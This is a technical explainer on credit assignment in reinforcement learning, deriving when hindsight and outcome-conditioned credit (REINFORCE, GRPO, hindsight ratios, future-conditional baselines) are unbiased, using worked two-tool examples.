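# Outcome conditioning in credit assignment: when learning from results is unbiased and when it is hindsight bias

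## Background on credit assignment, bias and chance

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Marvin Minsky wrote about it in 1961, and it remains a central difficulty of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. The problem gets harder as more actions come before a reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes agents that work through 10 to more than 100 turns of browsing, tool use or programming and then receive a single signal of success or failure. If such a run fails, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

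Using a result to assign credit can give unbiased estimates or lead to worse choices. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) use the outcome of a run to calculate credit. They weight rewards by the ratio of an action's probability given the outcome to its prior probability under the policy, and they prove that the resulting credit is correct on average. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models the record of a run in which an agent had picked the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with a log of how often each tool had worked, and chose a tool for the next run. These fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

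Both procedures condition on the outcome, meaning that they use what happened later to estimate how much an earlier action mattered. One is backed by a proof, while the other sometimes turned an agent against a sound decision. Not all of those choices were clear errors, because when the log did not say whether failures were independent of one another, a reader could reasonably suspect that the better tool had just broken. By Nakayashiki's measure, the effect was about 18 percentage points with those logs. It was still about 4 points when the log stated that failures were independent, which removed the reason for that suspicion.

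### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its states, actions, rewards and final result. The return is the total reward from a given step onward. Many papers discount later rewards. If a task has only one reward, given at the end and undiscounted, the return is that reward.

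Harutyunyan and colleagues define three standard quantities from these. The value V(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

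The averaging matters because of chance, the randomness in the environment that the action does not control. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) opens with two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers, and one wins a million dollars. Neither decision was better than the other, even though the returns were very different.

In a less extreme case that is easier to calculate, an agent must finish a task with one of two tools. Tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 60%, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent currently picks each tool half the time. So Q is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, V is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the advantage is +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. The agent doesn't know these numbers and has to learn from observing only which tool it picked and whether the reward was 1 or 0.

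### What a single run teaches

The basic method for learning from such observations is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced as a family of update rules. After each run, the agent changes its policy's parameters θ by

α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is a learning rate, R the return and b a baseline, a quantity subtracted to reduce noise. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen action more probable. If the result beat the baseline, the action becomes more likely in future, and if it fell short, less likely.

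For a single decision, the average reward of the policy is the sum over actions of π(a|s) × Q(s, a). Its gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, is the sum of ∇π(a|s) × Q(s, a). Since ∇π = π × ∇ log π, that sum equals the average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. The agent does not know Q, but the return of one run is a random quantity whose average is Q, so it can replace Q in this average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes this substitution as the step that makes REINFORCE practical but adds a lot of noise. Williams proved more generally that, with a common learning rate α, the average update equals α times the true gradient.

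Subtracting a baseline does not change the average policy gradient estimate, provided that the baseline does not depend on the action. Mishra and colleagues prove this in one line. The average of b(s) × ∇ log π(a|s) is b(s) times the sum of ∇π(a|s) over all actions, and because the probabilities always add up to 1, the gradient of their sum is zero. If the action affects b, b cannot come outside the sum and the proof fails. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) explain in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this is why researchers normally keep anything that happens after the action out of the baseline.

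The usual baseline is V, which is 0.75 for the two tools. A successful run of either tool then gets a score of +0.25, and a failed run gets −0.75. Over many runs, the average score is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15 for A and 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15 for B, which are exactly the two tools' advantages.

Failed runs of A and B both score −0.75, because each run's score depends only on its outcome. As a judgment of a single decision, the score is therefore completely outcome-biased.

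The full update has the same character. Let p be the probability of choosing A. The average reward is 0.6 + 0.3p, so the true slope is 0.3: raising p always helps. At p = 0.5, the factor ∇ log π is +2 after a choice of A and −2 after a choice of B. Four kinds of run are possible:

| Run | Share of runs | Score (R − 0.75) | Estimate of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45% | +0.25 | +0.5 |
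| A fails | 5% | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| B succeeds | 30% | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| B fails | 20% | −0.75 | +1.5 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.3, which is the correct value, but no single entry is 0.3. In 35% of runs (a failure of A or a success of B), the estimate has the wrong sign and pushes the policy toward the worse tool.

Bias is the gap between an estimate's average over repeated sampling and the true quantity, while variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. REINFORCE has no bias but high variance. Mesnard and colleagues describe the whole family of methods that credit an action with whatever reward follows it as "unbiased in expectation" but in need of a large amount of experience. In the two-tool example, raising the baseline from b = 0 to b = 0.75 reduces the variance of the slope estimates from 2.91 to 0.66 and leaves their average at 0.3.

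More data reduces variance but not bias. The average score over 100 runs of A will usually fall between 0.09 and 0.21, and the average over 10,000 runs will usually fall in a much narrower range. A procedure that recorded the −0.75 for each failure of A but 0 for each success would converge just as reliably, but to −0.075, which has the wrong sign. So "unbiased" describes a procedure's average over many runs and doesn't guarantee that any single verdict is correct.

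### Credit from a group of runs

Much of the recent work on language models uses a descendant of REINFORCE called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and these runs form a group. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the credit for each action in a run is the run's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean replaces a separately trained model of V.

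Suppose that in a group of four runs with the two tools, A fails once and succeeds once, and B succeeds twice. The mean is 0.75. Before the division, the failed run of A gets −0.75 and the others get +0.25 each, so the update moves the policy toward B. Another group will usually correct this. If all runs in a group end alike, each result equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. With four runs, this happens about 32% of the time in this example.

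The proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the action, but the group mean includes the run's own reward, which does. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this matters little when there is no division by the standard deviation. The update then equals the one obtained from the mean of the *other* runs, which is a valid baseline, multiplied by (G − 1)/G for a group of G runs. For groups of four, the average slope estimate is 0.225 instead of 0.3. The direction is still right, and a larger learning rate makes up the difference.

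The division, however, changes the objective. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the value instead of the value itself. This does not change how policies rank on a single task, but it changes how much each task counts when there are several. The paper also shows that as groups grow, the variance of the update approaches that of an ideal estimator that knows V in advance. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) starts from the fact that in small groups the mean is a noisy estimate of the expected reward. A run's credit therefore also depends on the luck of the other runs in its group.

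GRPO compares runs with one another but not the steps within a run. Mishra and colleagues show that when the only reward comes at the end, the decisive reasoning step and the filler around it get identical credit. They also point to an error in tasks with several stages. GRPO measures every step against the value of the starting state, but a step's advantage is defined relative to the state in which the agent took it. Suppose an early blunder cuts the chance of success from 75% to 10%, and the run fails even though the agent's next step is sensible. That sensible step scores −0.75 when measured from the starting state, but −0.10 when measured from the state in which the agent took it.

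Mishra and colleagues count this as a bias of GRPO, and it does bias the credit given to the individual step. It is less serious for the policy update. The extra −0.65 was already determined before the agent chose the sensible step, so it acts as a baseline and cancels over many runs. In a post-mortem of a single failure, it doesn't cancel and can be badly misleading about which steps were to blame.

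### Judging one finished run

A trajectory-reading judge, which can be a person or a model, produces a post-mortem by scoring the steps of one finished trajectory from its text alone. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests the simplest version: a language model receives a question and the complete log of a failed attempt by a team of agents, and must name the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive error occurred. This task presupposes that there was a decisive error. If the log recorded a chance failure of tool A, the correct answer would be that nobody made a mistake. A judge who reads only failures also never sees the nine successes in ten that, in REINFORCE, outweigh the −0.75.

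Psychologists have named two errors that a judge in this position can make. Hindsight bias is thinking, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. For example, after tool A fails, the judge may come to believe that it was likely to fail. Outcome bias is rating a decision by its result when the result adds nothing about the quality of the decision, as when the judge accepts that the risk was 10% but still calls the choice poor. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) separated the two by telling people the odds and varying the result.

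Neither definition forbids using outcomes. Baron and Hershey allow that a result can be evidence about what the decision maker knew, if the judge does not already know it. People can also learn about the odds in similar cases from results, as they learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards, but Baron and Hershey add that this helps only over a sequence of similar decisions. How much to learn from one result depends on the earlier results. If tool A has succeeded in 162 of 180 logged runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 89.5%, which is no reason to switch to tool B. Nakayashiki designed the experimental tasks so that the better tool stayed ahead by at least 10 percentage points after any single further result.

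Later events can also reveal what an action did. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models in a simulated household with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. Models that chose the actions often put the mug down cold. When the same models judged recorded steps, they scored the first step of a successful detour higher if they could read the whole trajectory rather than only the part up to that step. For one model, JEV, the mean score rose from 0.41 to 0.59. All of those trajectories had ended well, so outcome bias could explain part of the rise, even though Liu and colleagues had masked the outcome labels. A further test suggests that outcome bias is not the whole explanation. Within the same trajectory, JEV scored steps that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher than steps that changed nothing, and the outcome those steps share cannot produce that gap.

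Putting down a cold mug leaves the task unfinished every time, so the later record shows a consequence of the action. When tool A fails, the later record mostly reflects bad luck, though the text of the run may look much the same in both cases. This raises two separate questions: which corrections make outcome conditioning unbiased, and under what assumptions; and whether a judge with only one trajectory to read can make any of those corrections.

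## The likelihood-ratio correction in hindsight credit assignment

REINFORCE learns about an action only from runs that contain it. When an agent choosing between tools A and B picks B and succeeds, the update raises the probability of B, and the probability of A falls only because the two must add up to 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues count this among four weaknesses of the usual methods. The others are high variance, errors when the agent sees only part of the state, and a reliance on time, since many methods give most of the credit for a reward to the actions just before it.

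A value function predicts the rewards that will follow an action, whereas hindsight credit assignment starts from an outcome that has already occurred and calculates how much each earlier action contributed to it. The calculation uses importance sampling, which estimates an average under one probability distribution with samples from another. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, and on average this exactly corrects the distortion from sampling from the other distribution. Here the two distributions are the policy and the distribution of actions given the outcome.

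### The hindsight distribution and its ratio

Harutyunyan and colleagues define two versions of the hindsight distribution. For a future state y, h(a|s, y) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it reached y a certain number of steps later. For a return z, h(a|s, z) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that its return from s onward was z. Both probabilities are taken over the runs that the current policy produces from s.

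For the two tools, counting runs is enough to find h. Of 100 runs, 50 use A and 50 use B, and on average 45 of the A runs and 30 of the B runs succeed. A therefore accounts for 45 of the 75 successes, so h(A|success) = 0.6. It accounts for 5 of the 25 failures, so h(A|failure) = 0.2. Dividing by the policy's probability of 0.5 gives the hindsight ratio, h/π:

| Tool | Outcome | h | h/π |
|---|---|---|---|
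| A | success | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A | failure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | success | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | failure | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Bayes' rule shows what these ratios mean. It states that

h(a|s, outcome) = P(outcome|s, a) × π(a|s) / P(outcome|s)

where P(outcome|s) is the chance of the outcome when the policy picks the action as usual. Dividing both sides by π(a|s) leaves

h(a|s, outcome) / π(a|s) = P(outcome|s, a) / P(outcome|s)

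The ratio is the factor by which choosing a changes the probability of the outcome. Tool A raises the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.9, which gives the ratio of 1.2 in the table. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely than it is on average under the policy, and a ratio below 1 means less likely. At 1 the outcome carries no information about the action, and at 0 the action rules the outcome out.

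The ratio always compares an action with the policy's own mix of actions. If the agent came to use A every time, its overall chance of success would equal its chance of success with A, 0.9, and A's ratio would fall to 1 even though the tool worked as well as before.

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that the average logarithm of the ratio equals the information a step carries about the return, given the history before it. For the two tools, knowing which one was used removes only about 0.09 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a run will succeed. Arumugam and colleagues argue that credit assignment is hard because steps carry little information about the return, not because rewards are rare. Adding a constant to every reward would make rewards frequent without making it easier to tell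 which actions matter.

### Finding Q from runs of any action

The ratio makes it possible to calculate Q(s, a) without restricting the average to runs that begin with a. The agent can choose its first action freely from the policy:

Q(s, a) = average over runs from s of [h(a|s, Z) / π(a|s) × Z]

where Z is the return of the run. The proof takes three lines:

Q(s, a) = Σ z × P(z|s, a)

= Σ z × P(z|s) × [P(z|s, a) / P(z|s)]

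= Σ z × P(z|s) × [h(a|s, z) / π(a|s)]

The sums run over all possible returns z. The first line defines Q, the second multiplies and divides by P(z|s), and the third applies Bayes' rule. Because P(z|s) is the distribution of returns under the policy, the last line is an average over ordinary runs of the policy.

In the two-tool example, only successes contribute because a failure has a return of 0. So Q(A) = 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 and Q(B) = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which are the correct values.

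Each success now counts 1.2 toward A and 0.8 toward B, whichever tool the agent used. To update the policy, the agent multiplies each action's weighted return by ∇π(a|s) and adds the results. If p is the probability of choosing A, raising p lowers the probability of B equally, so each success gives a slope of 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4. Even a success with B, the worse tool, therefore moves the policy toward A. Each failure gives a slope of 0. Since 75% of runs succeed, the average slope is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which equals the true slope.

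In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) explain why the all-actions estimate has lower variance. For a single decision, it is the REINFORCE estimate without a baseline, averaged over the hindsight distribution. Plain REINFORCE gives +2 for a success with A and −2 for a success with B. Since 60% of successes come from A, the average over successes is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Ramesh and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the variance of a single-decision estimate. Here it cuts the variance from 2.91 to 0.03.

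This improvement depends on information that a new agent does not have. Anyone who knows that the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8 already knows that A succeeds 1.5 times as often as B. The proof assumes h is known, but a real agent has to learn it, usually by training a classifier to predict its past actions from the state and the outcome.

### Weighting each reward separately

When rewards arrive at several points in a run, Harutyunyan and colleagues use the state-based version of h to weight each one on its own:

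Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of Σ γᵏ × [h(a|s, Sₖ) / π(a|s)] × Rₖ

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, Sₖ and Rₖ are the state and reward k steps later, γ is the discount factor, and the sum starts at k = 1. The average is again over runs with a free first action. The proof repeats the three lines above for each step, using the probability of reaching a state instead of the probability of a return. Subtracting V changes the weight on each later reward to (h/π − 1).

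A reward that the action could not influence then gets no weight. Suppose a coin flip adds either 0 or 10 points after the agent uses a tool. REINFORCE includes those points in the score of whichever tool the agent picked, and needs many runs to average them out. If the state at the coin flip is equally likely after either tool, its ratio is 1 and its weight is 0, so the bonus does not affect the comparison between tools.

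How much the correction helps therefore depends on how much the outcome reveals about the action. If the state at the coin flip also records which tool the agent used, h becomes 1 for that tool and 0 for the other. The ratios are then 2 and 0, and the bonus counts in full. The estimates are still correct on average, but they are no better than those of REINFORCE. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, prove that this happens whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. A complete transcript of a run is an extreme case, because it records every action.

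Ramesh and colleagues propose conditioning on less information about the outcome. Their proof of unbiasedness covers any description of the outcome that is "fully predictive" of the reward, meaning that the earlier state and action add no information about the reward once the description is known. The reward itself meets this condition. They also condition on the reward when assigning credit for the immediate reward, which removes the separate term r(s, a).

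### Finding V from runs of one action

Turning the ratio upside down gives a different result. Averaged over runs that began with action a, the weighted return equals the value of the state:

V(s) = average over runs from s that began with a of [π(a|s) / h(a|s, Z) × Z]

The proof follows the same pattern from the other end:

V(s) = Σ z × P(z|s)

= Σ z × P(z|s, a) × [P(z|s) / P(z|s, a)]

= Σ z × P(z|s, a) × [π(a|s) / h(a|s, z)]

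Runs of A succeed more often than the policy's runs as a whole, so each of their successes counts for only 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which gives 0.9 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.75. Runs of B succeed less often, so each success counts for 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which gives 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. Runs of either tool alone are enough to recover V.

The plain average return of runs that began with a is Q(s, a). Subtracting the weighted average from it gives the advantage:

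advantage(s, a) = average over runs from s that began with a of [(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, Z)) × Z]

A success with A gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 0.17, and a success with B gets 1 − 0.5/0.4, or −0.25. Failures get 0. Averaged over successes and failures, the credit is 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, which are the true advantages.

### Why the policy gradient stays unbiased

Harutyunyan and colleagues use this quantity in place of R − b in the REINFORCE update. It equals the return minus a baseline of (π/h) × Z. That baseline seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because it depends on both the action and the result.

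The rule is stricter than necessary. The baseline may differ from run to run, as long as its average is the same for every action. The V form guarantees this because (π/h) × Z averages V(s) whichever action the agent took. The baseline's average effect on the gradient is then zero, as it is with V(s) itself. For the two tools, the baseline is 0.83 after a success with A, 1.25 after a success with B and 0 after any failure, but it averages 0.75 for each tool.

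The table compares the slope estimates that each method makes from a single run, using the exact h:

| Run | Share of runs | REINFORCE, baseline 0.75 | Return × (1 − π/h) | All actions, weighted by h/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45% | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.4 |
| A fails | 5% | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B succeeds | 30% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| B fails | 20% | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
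| Variance | | 0.66 | 0.035 | 0.03 |

In this example, neither hindsight method moves the policy toward the worse tool, whereas REINFORCE does so in 35% of runs. But the credit from one run should not be read as a judgment of that run. Suppose the designer gives 0 for success and −1 for failure, which changes nothing about the tools. Every success now gets a credit of 0. A failure with A gets (1 − 0.5/0.2) × (−1) = +1.5, and a failure with B gets −0.375. The average credits are still 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, but the credit for a failure with A, the better tool, has risen from 0 to +1.5.

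Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) raise a different objection in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They argue that reweighting by hindsight often fails to separate skill from luck. In their test task, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward whatever the agent does. An agent that acts at random gets a reward half the time on either branch, so the first action's ratio is 1 whichever branch it leads to, and (1 − π/h) gives it no credit.

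Li and colleagues think that the first action deserves more credit on the skill branch, where a different last action would have changed the result. Their method simulates the run again with some actions replaced, keeping the original chance events wherever the new run matches the old one, and divides the difference in return among the actions. The disagreement is about what credit should measure. For an agent that will go on acting at random, both branches have the same value, so an advantage of zero is correct. Once the agent learns which last action gives the higher return, the skill branch becomes more valuable and the ratio for choosing that branch rises above 1.

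### Counting an action's influence twice

The Q form and the V form are easy to confuse because each multiplies a return by a ratio of the same two probabilities. A common mistake is to multiply the return of a run in which the agent chose a by h/π, on the reasoning that a relevant action should get more credit.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the result is easy to derive. Runs that began with a succeed with probability Q. Each success gets the weight h/π, which by Bayes' rule is Q/V. The average is therefore

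Q × (Q / V) = Q² / V

The action's influence enters twice, through how often its runs succeed and through the ratio. For tool A the result is 0.81/0.75 = 1.08, more than the largest reward a run can earn. For tool B it is 0.36/0.75 = 0.48. The correct values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the gap between the tools has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6.

Within one state, the better action still scores higher, because V is the same for all actions and squaring positive numbers preserves their order. The error might therefore go unnoticed if an agent only needs to choose between tools. But it can rank actions from different states in the wrong order. In a second state where both tools succeed 95% of the time, every ratio is 1 and both tools score 0.95. Tool A scores 1.08 in the original state, even though it is less likely to succeed there.

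When more than one of the possible returns differs from zero, even the ranking of actions within a state can change. Suppose an agent chooses equally among three tools, two of which always earn 10 points while the third always earns 9. Each of the two better tools accounts for half of the runs that earn 10, so its ratio is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and its score is 15. Only the third tool ever earns 9, so its ratio is 3 and it gets by far the highest score, 27, even though it is the worst of the three.

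Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They first present the Q form with its weights, then define an action's credit as h/π times the return of the run that contains it. The credits they use in training do not exactly equal Q²/V, because they estimate the ratio by prompting a language model, limit its size, and add the standardized product to the GRPO credit.

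There are four ways to combine the two kinds of average with the two weights, and only two of them are correct:

| Runs in the average | Weight on the return | Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action free | h/π | Q | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Began with the action | π/h | V | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Began with the action | h/π | Q²/V | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| First action free | π/h | V²/Q | 0.63 | 0.94 |

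The last row is worse than double-counting because it ranks B above A. The terminology makes this mistake more likely. *HINDSIGHT-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) calls π/h the "hindsight ratio", so a ratio above 1 there means that the action made the return less likely.

### What the proofs assume

The correction is unbiased only if the estimate of h is perfectly accurate, as Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) stress in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the estimate ignored the outcome, it would equal π, every ratio would be 1, and both tools would seem to be worth 0.75. Estimating h(A|success) as 0.4 instead of 0.6 would swap the two tools' estimated values, and more runs would not correct either error.

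Errors in h matter most for rare actions, because the ratio divides h by π. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.01 in h changes the ratio by 1. With a success rate of 75%, that shifts the estimate of Q by 0.75.

Attempts to stabilize the ratios can introduce new errors. Velu and colleagues tested a version that clips π/h to between 0 and 1, and found that learning became more stable but still fell short. With this clipping, (1 − π/h) × Z cannot be negative when returns are positive, so a success with B would get 0 instead of −0.25, and B's estimated advantage would be 0 instead of −0.15.

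An exact h can also go out of date, because Bayes' rule includes π and so h changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the agent has learned to choose A 80% of the time, which raises its success rate to 84%. The correct h(A|success) is then 0.72/0.84, or about 0.86. If the agent keeps using the old values of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the ratios are 0.75 and 2, and the estimates of Q are 0.63 for A and 1.68 for B. The update would push the policy back toward B, the worse tool.

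*Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, a master's thesis by Schubert (2022), identified this lag as the main weakness of the state-based method. Extra training on runs from a different policy could make the learned h worse. With the exact h, however, the method clearly outperformed the standard one on all the thesis's tasks. Ramesh and colleagues add that, because of this lag, designers usually train h only on the latest runs and cannot rely on older, stored runs.

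Alipov and colleagues reduce the problem by building the current policy into the model, so the model only has to learn how the outcome should change the policy's probabilities. For the two tools, h(a|success) is proportional to π(a) times the tool's success rate. When the policy changes, the success rates stay the same, so only π needs updating. In a longer task, the success rates would change too, because success would also depend on the agent's later actions.

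### Outcomes that an action rules out

The Q form requires only that π(a|s) be above zero. The V form also requires that every return possible from the state be possible after the action. Otherwise the average over runs of that action leaves out some of the returns that contribute to V, and no weighting can restore them.

Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions whose rewards are always 1 and −2. The policy chooses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so V is 0 and the true advantages are 1 and −2. Each reward identifies its action, so h is 1, and the formula gives (1 − 2/3) × 1 = 1/3 and (1 − 1/3) × (−2) = −4/3. Both advantages are wrong even though h is correct. The Q form gives the correct values, 1 and −2.

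In that case the policy still moves in the right direction, but in other cases it may not. Suppose the two actions always give rewards of 2 and 1, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p. Their credits are then 2(1 − p) and p, which are equal when p = 2/3. Above that point the worse action gets more credit, so the agent would settle at choosing the better action only two thirds of the time.

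Tasks that end in success or failure meet the condition as long as both results remain possible after every action. An irreversible mistake that rules out success violates it. Suppose an agent chooses equally among three actions with success rates of 90%, 30% and 0%. V is 0.4, and the true advantages are +0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. The formula gives the correct values for the first two actions. But every run of the third action has a return of 0, so its credit is 0 whatever the ratio. The formula therefore ranks the third action, which never succeeds, above the second, which succeeds 30% of the time.

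Mesnard and colleagues extend the π/h correction from returns to any later information, as part of a wider theory of baselines that use the future. They again require that knowing the later information not rule out any action the policy could have taken. In their simplest counterexample, this condition fails because the later information is the action itself.

### Which runs enter the average

The Q form must average over runs in which the current policy chooses every action, including the first, while the V form must average over runs that begin with action a and then follow the same policy. A collection of only successes meets neither requirement. On such a collection, the Q form would give the ratios 1.2 and 0.8 without multiplying them by the success rate of 0.75. On a collection of only failures, both forms would give 0 for every action because there is no reward.

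The proofs above cover complete runs. Many algorithms instead stop after a fixed number of steps and add an estimate of V for the rest, which is called bootstrapping. Harutyunyan and colleagues offered a theorem for this case too, but Meulemans and colleagues found that its proof wrongly treats two quantities as independent. They had no simple fix for the error, but they proved a replacement theorem that weights the final estimate of V by the probability of the action given the state reached at exactly the last step, rather than at any step along the way.

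### Using hindsight for credit but not for action

Like a policy, the hindsight distribution assigns a probability to each action in a state, so an agent could choose its actions from h(a|s, success). Harutyunyan and colleagues' agent instead always acts from π and uses h only to calculate updates to π. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with upside-down reinforcement learning, a related family of methods in which the agent chooses its actions from a model conditioned on the desired return.

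An agent that chose between the two tools according to h(a|success) would choose A 60% of the time and succeed in 78% of runs. This is better than the original 75% but well below the 90% it would get by always choosing A. The agent falls short because h gives how often each tool appears in the current policy's successful runs, which depends partly on how often that policy chose each tool.

The difference is clearer when the policy rarely uses the better tool. If the agent chooses A only 10% of the time, A produces 9 successes in every 100 runs and B produces 54. Then h(A|success) is about 0.14 and h(B|success) about 0.86, so most successful runs used the worse tool. Dividing by π corrects for how often the agent tried each tool, giving ratios of 1.43 for A and 0.95 for B.

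## Using later information in a baseline without bias

The hindsight ratio changes the weight of a return. An agent can also correct for later events by changing the baseline it subtracts from the return. If the baseline measures how lucky a run was, the remainder is closer to a measure of skill.

Mesnard and colleagues explain this with a football game. Alice joins a game with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her partner Megan is a strong player and scores the winning goal. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so REINFORCE makes everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. The usual baseline doesn't help, because before the game Alice did not know how good Megan was and could only expect to win half the time. The baseline is therefore 0, and the win still counts as +1.

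After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. Suppose teams with Megan win 95% of their games. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, their average result is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With this as the baseline, the win scores only +0.1, so Alice learns little from a victory she owed to Megan. A loss would have scored −1.9. Mesnard and colleagues consider this baseline valid because Alice's play did not affect Megan's skill.

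Luck here means everything that affects the return other than the action that is getting credit. It includes the agent's own later actions.

### Why the future cannot enter freely

A baseline may depend on the future, as the one in the V form does, as long as its average is the same for every action.

Using the return itself as the baseline is the simplest way to break this condition. Every run then gets a score of Z − Z = 0, and the agent learns nothing. Information that merely reveals the action also removes the learning signal on average. Given a transcript that names the tool, the best prediction of the return is 0.9 for tool A and 0.6 for tool B. Single runs still get positive and negative scores, but the average is 0 for both tools. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because the agent treats every outcome as chance and every action as equivalent.

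### Weighting the baseline

Let Φ stand for any information from later in the run, and let V(s, Φ) be the average return of the runs from s that share it. The future-conditional policy gradient, which Mesnard and colleagues introduced, gives each run the score

Z − [π(a|s) / P(a|s, Φ)] × V(s, Φ)

where P(a|s, Φ) is the probability that the agent took action a, given the state and the later information. The proof is the one for the V form, with Φ in place of the return: the weight turns an average over runs that began with a into an average over all runs from s. The baseline therefore averages V(s) whichever action the agent took, and the update is unbiased. This requires, as before, that Φ not rule out any action the policy could have taken. It does not require V(s, Φ) to be accurate. Any other function of s and Φ would also have the same average for every action, whereas an error in P(a|s,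 Φ) can cause bias.

The return form of hindsight credit is a special case. If Φ is the return Z, all runs with the same Φ have the same return, so V(s, Φ) = Z, and P(a|s, Φ) is the hindsight distribution h(a|s, Z). The score becomes Z − (π/h) × Z = (1 − π/h) × Z. Mesnard and colleagues get the state-based form by applying the formula to each reward separately, with the later state as Φ.

The weights add noise of their own, so this method does not always have lower variance than the ordinary baseline V(s).

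### Using only information that is independent of the action

If Φ is independent of the action given the state, P(a|s, Φ) equals π(a|s), the weight is 1, and the score is simply Z − V(s, Φ). Mesnard and colleagues call this the counterfactual policy gradient. They prove that it is unbiased and that its advantage estimate never has higher variance than the ordinary one, Z − V(s). For runs from a given state, the two variances are

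Var[Z − V(s, Φ)] = average of Z² − average of V(s, Φ)²

Var[Z − V(s)] = average of Z² − V(s)²

V(s) is the average of V(s, Φ), and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. The reduction equals the variance of V(s, Φ), so later information helps to the extent that it changes the expected return.

This guarantee applies to the advantage estimate but not to the full update, which multiplies that estimate by ∇ log π. Suppose an agent uses one tool 90% of the time and earns +1 or −1 from it, depending on a coin flip that it sees afterwards. The other tool always earns 0. Including the coin flip in the baseline reduces the variance of the advantage estimate from 0.9 to 0.09. But it adds the coin's noise to the advantage estimate for the rarely used tool, where ∇ log π is large, so the variance of the full update rises from 1.1 to 8.1.

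### A server outage in the baseline

Suppose an outage hits 10% of runs whichever tool the agent uses, and every run during an outage fails. In the other runs, tool A always succeeds and tool B fails a third of the time. Their overall success rates are still 90% and 60%. Without an outage, 75 of every 90 runs succeed, so the baseline is 0.83 for those runs and 0 for runs during an outage.

A success now scores +0.17, an ordinary failure scores −0.83, and a failure during an outage scores 0. The average is 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.15 for A and 0.6 × 0.17 − 0.3 × 0.83 = −0.15 for B. These are the true advantages, and the agent no longer gets −0.75 for choosing the better tool during an outage. The variance of the slope estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.41.

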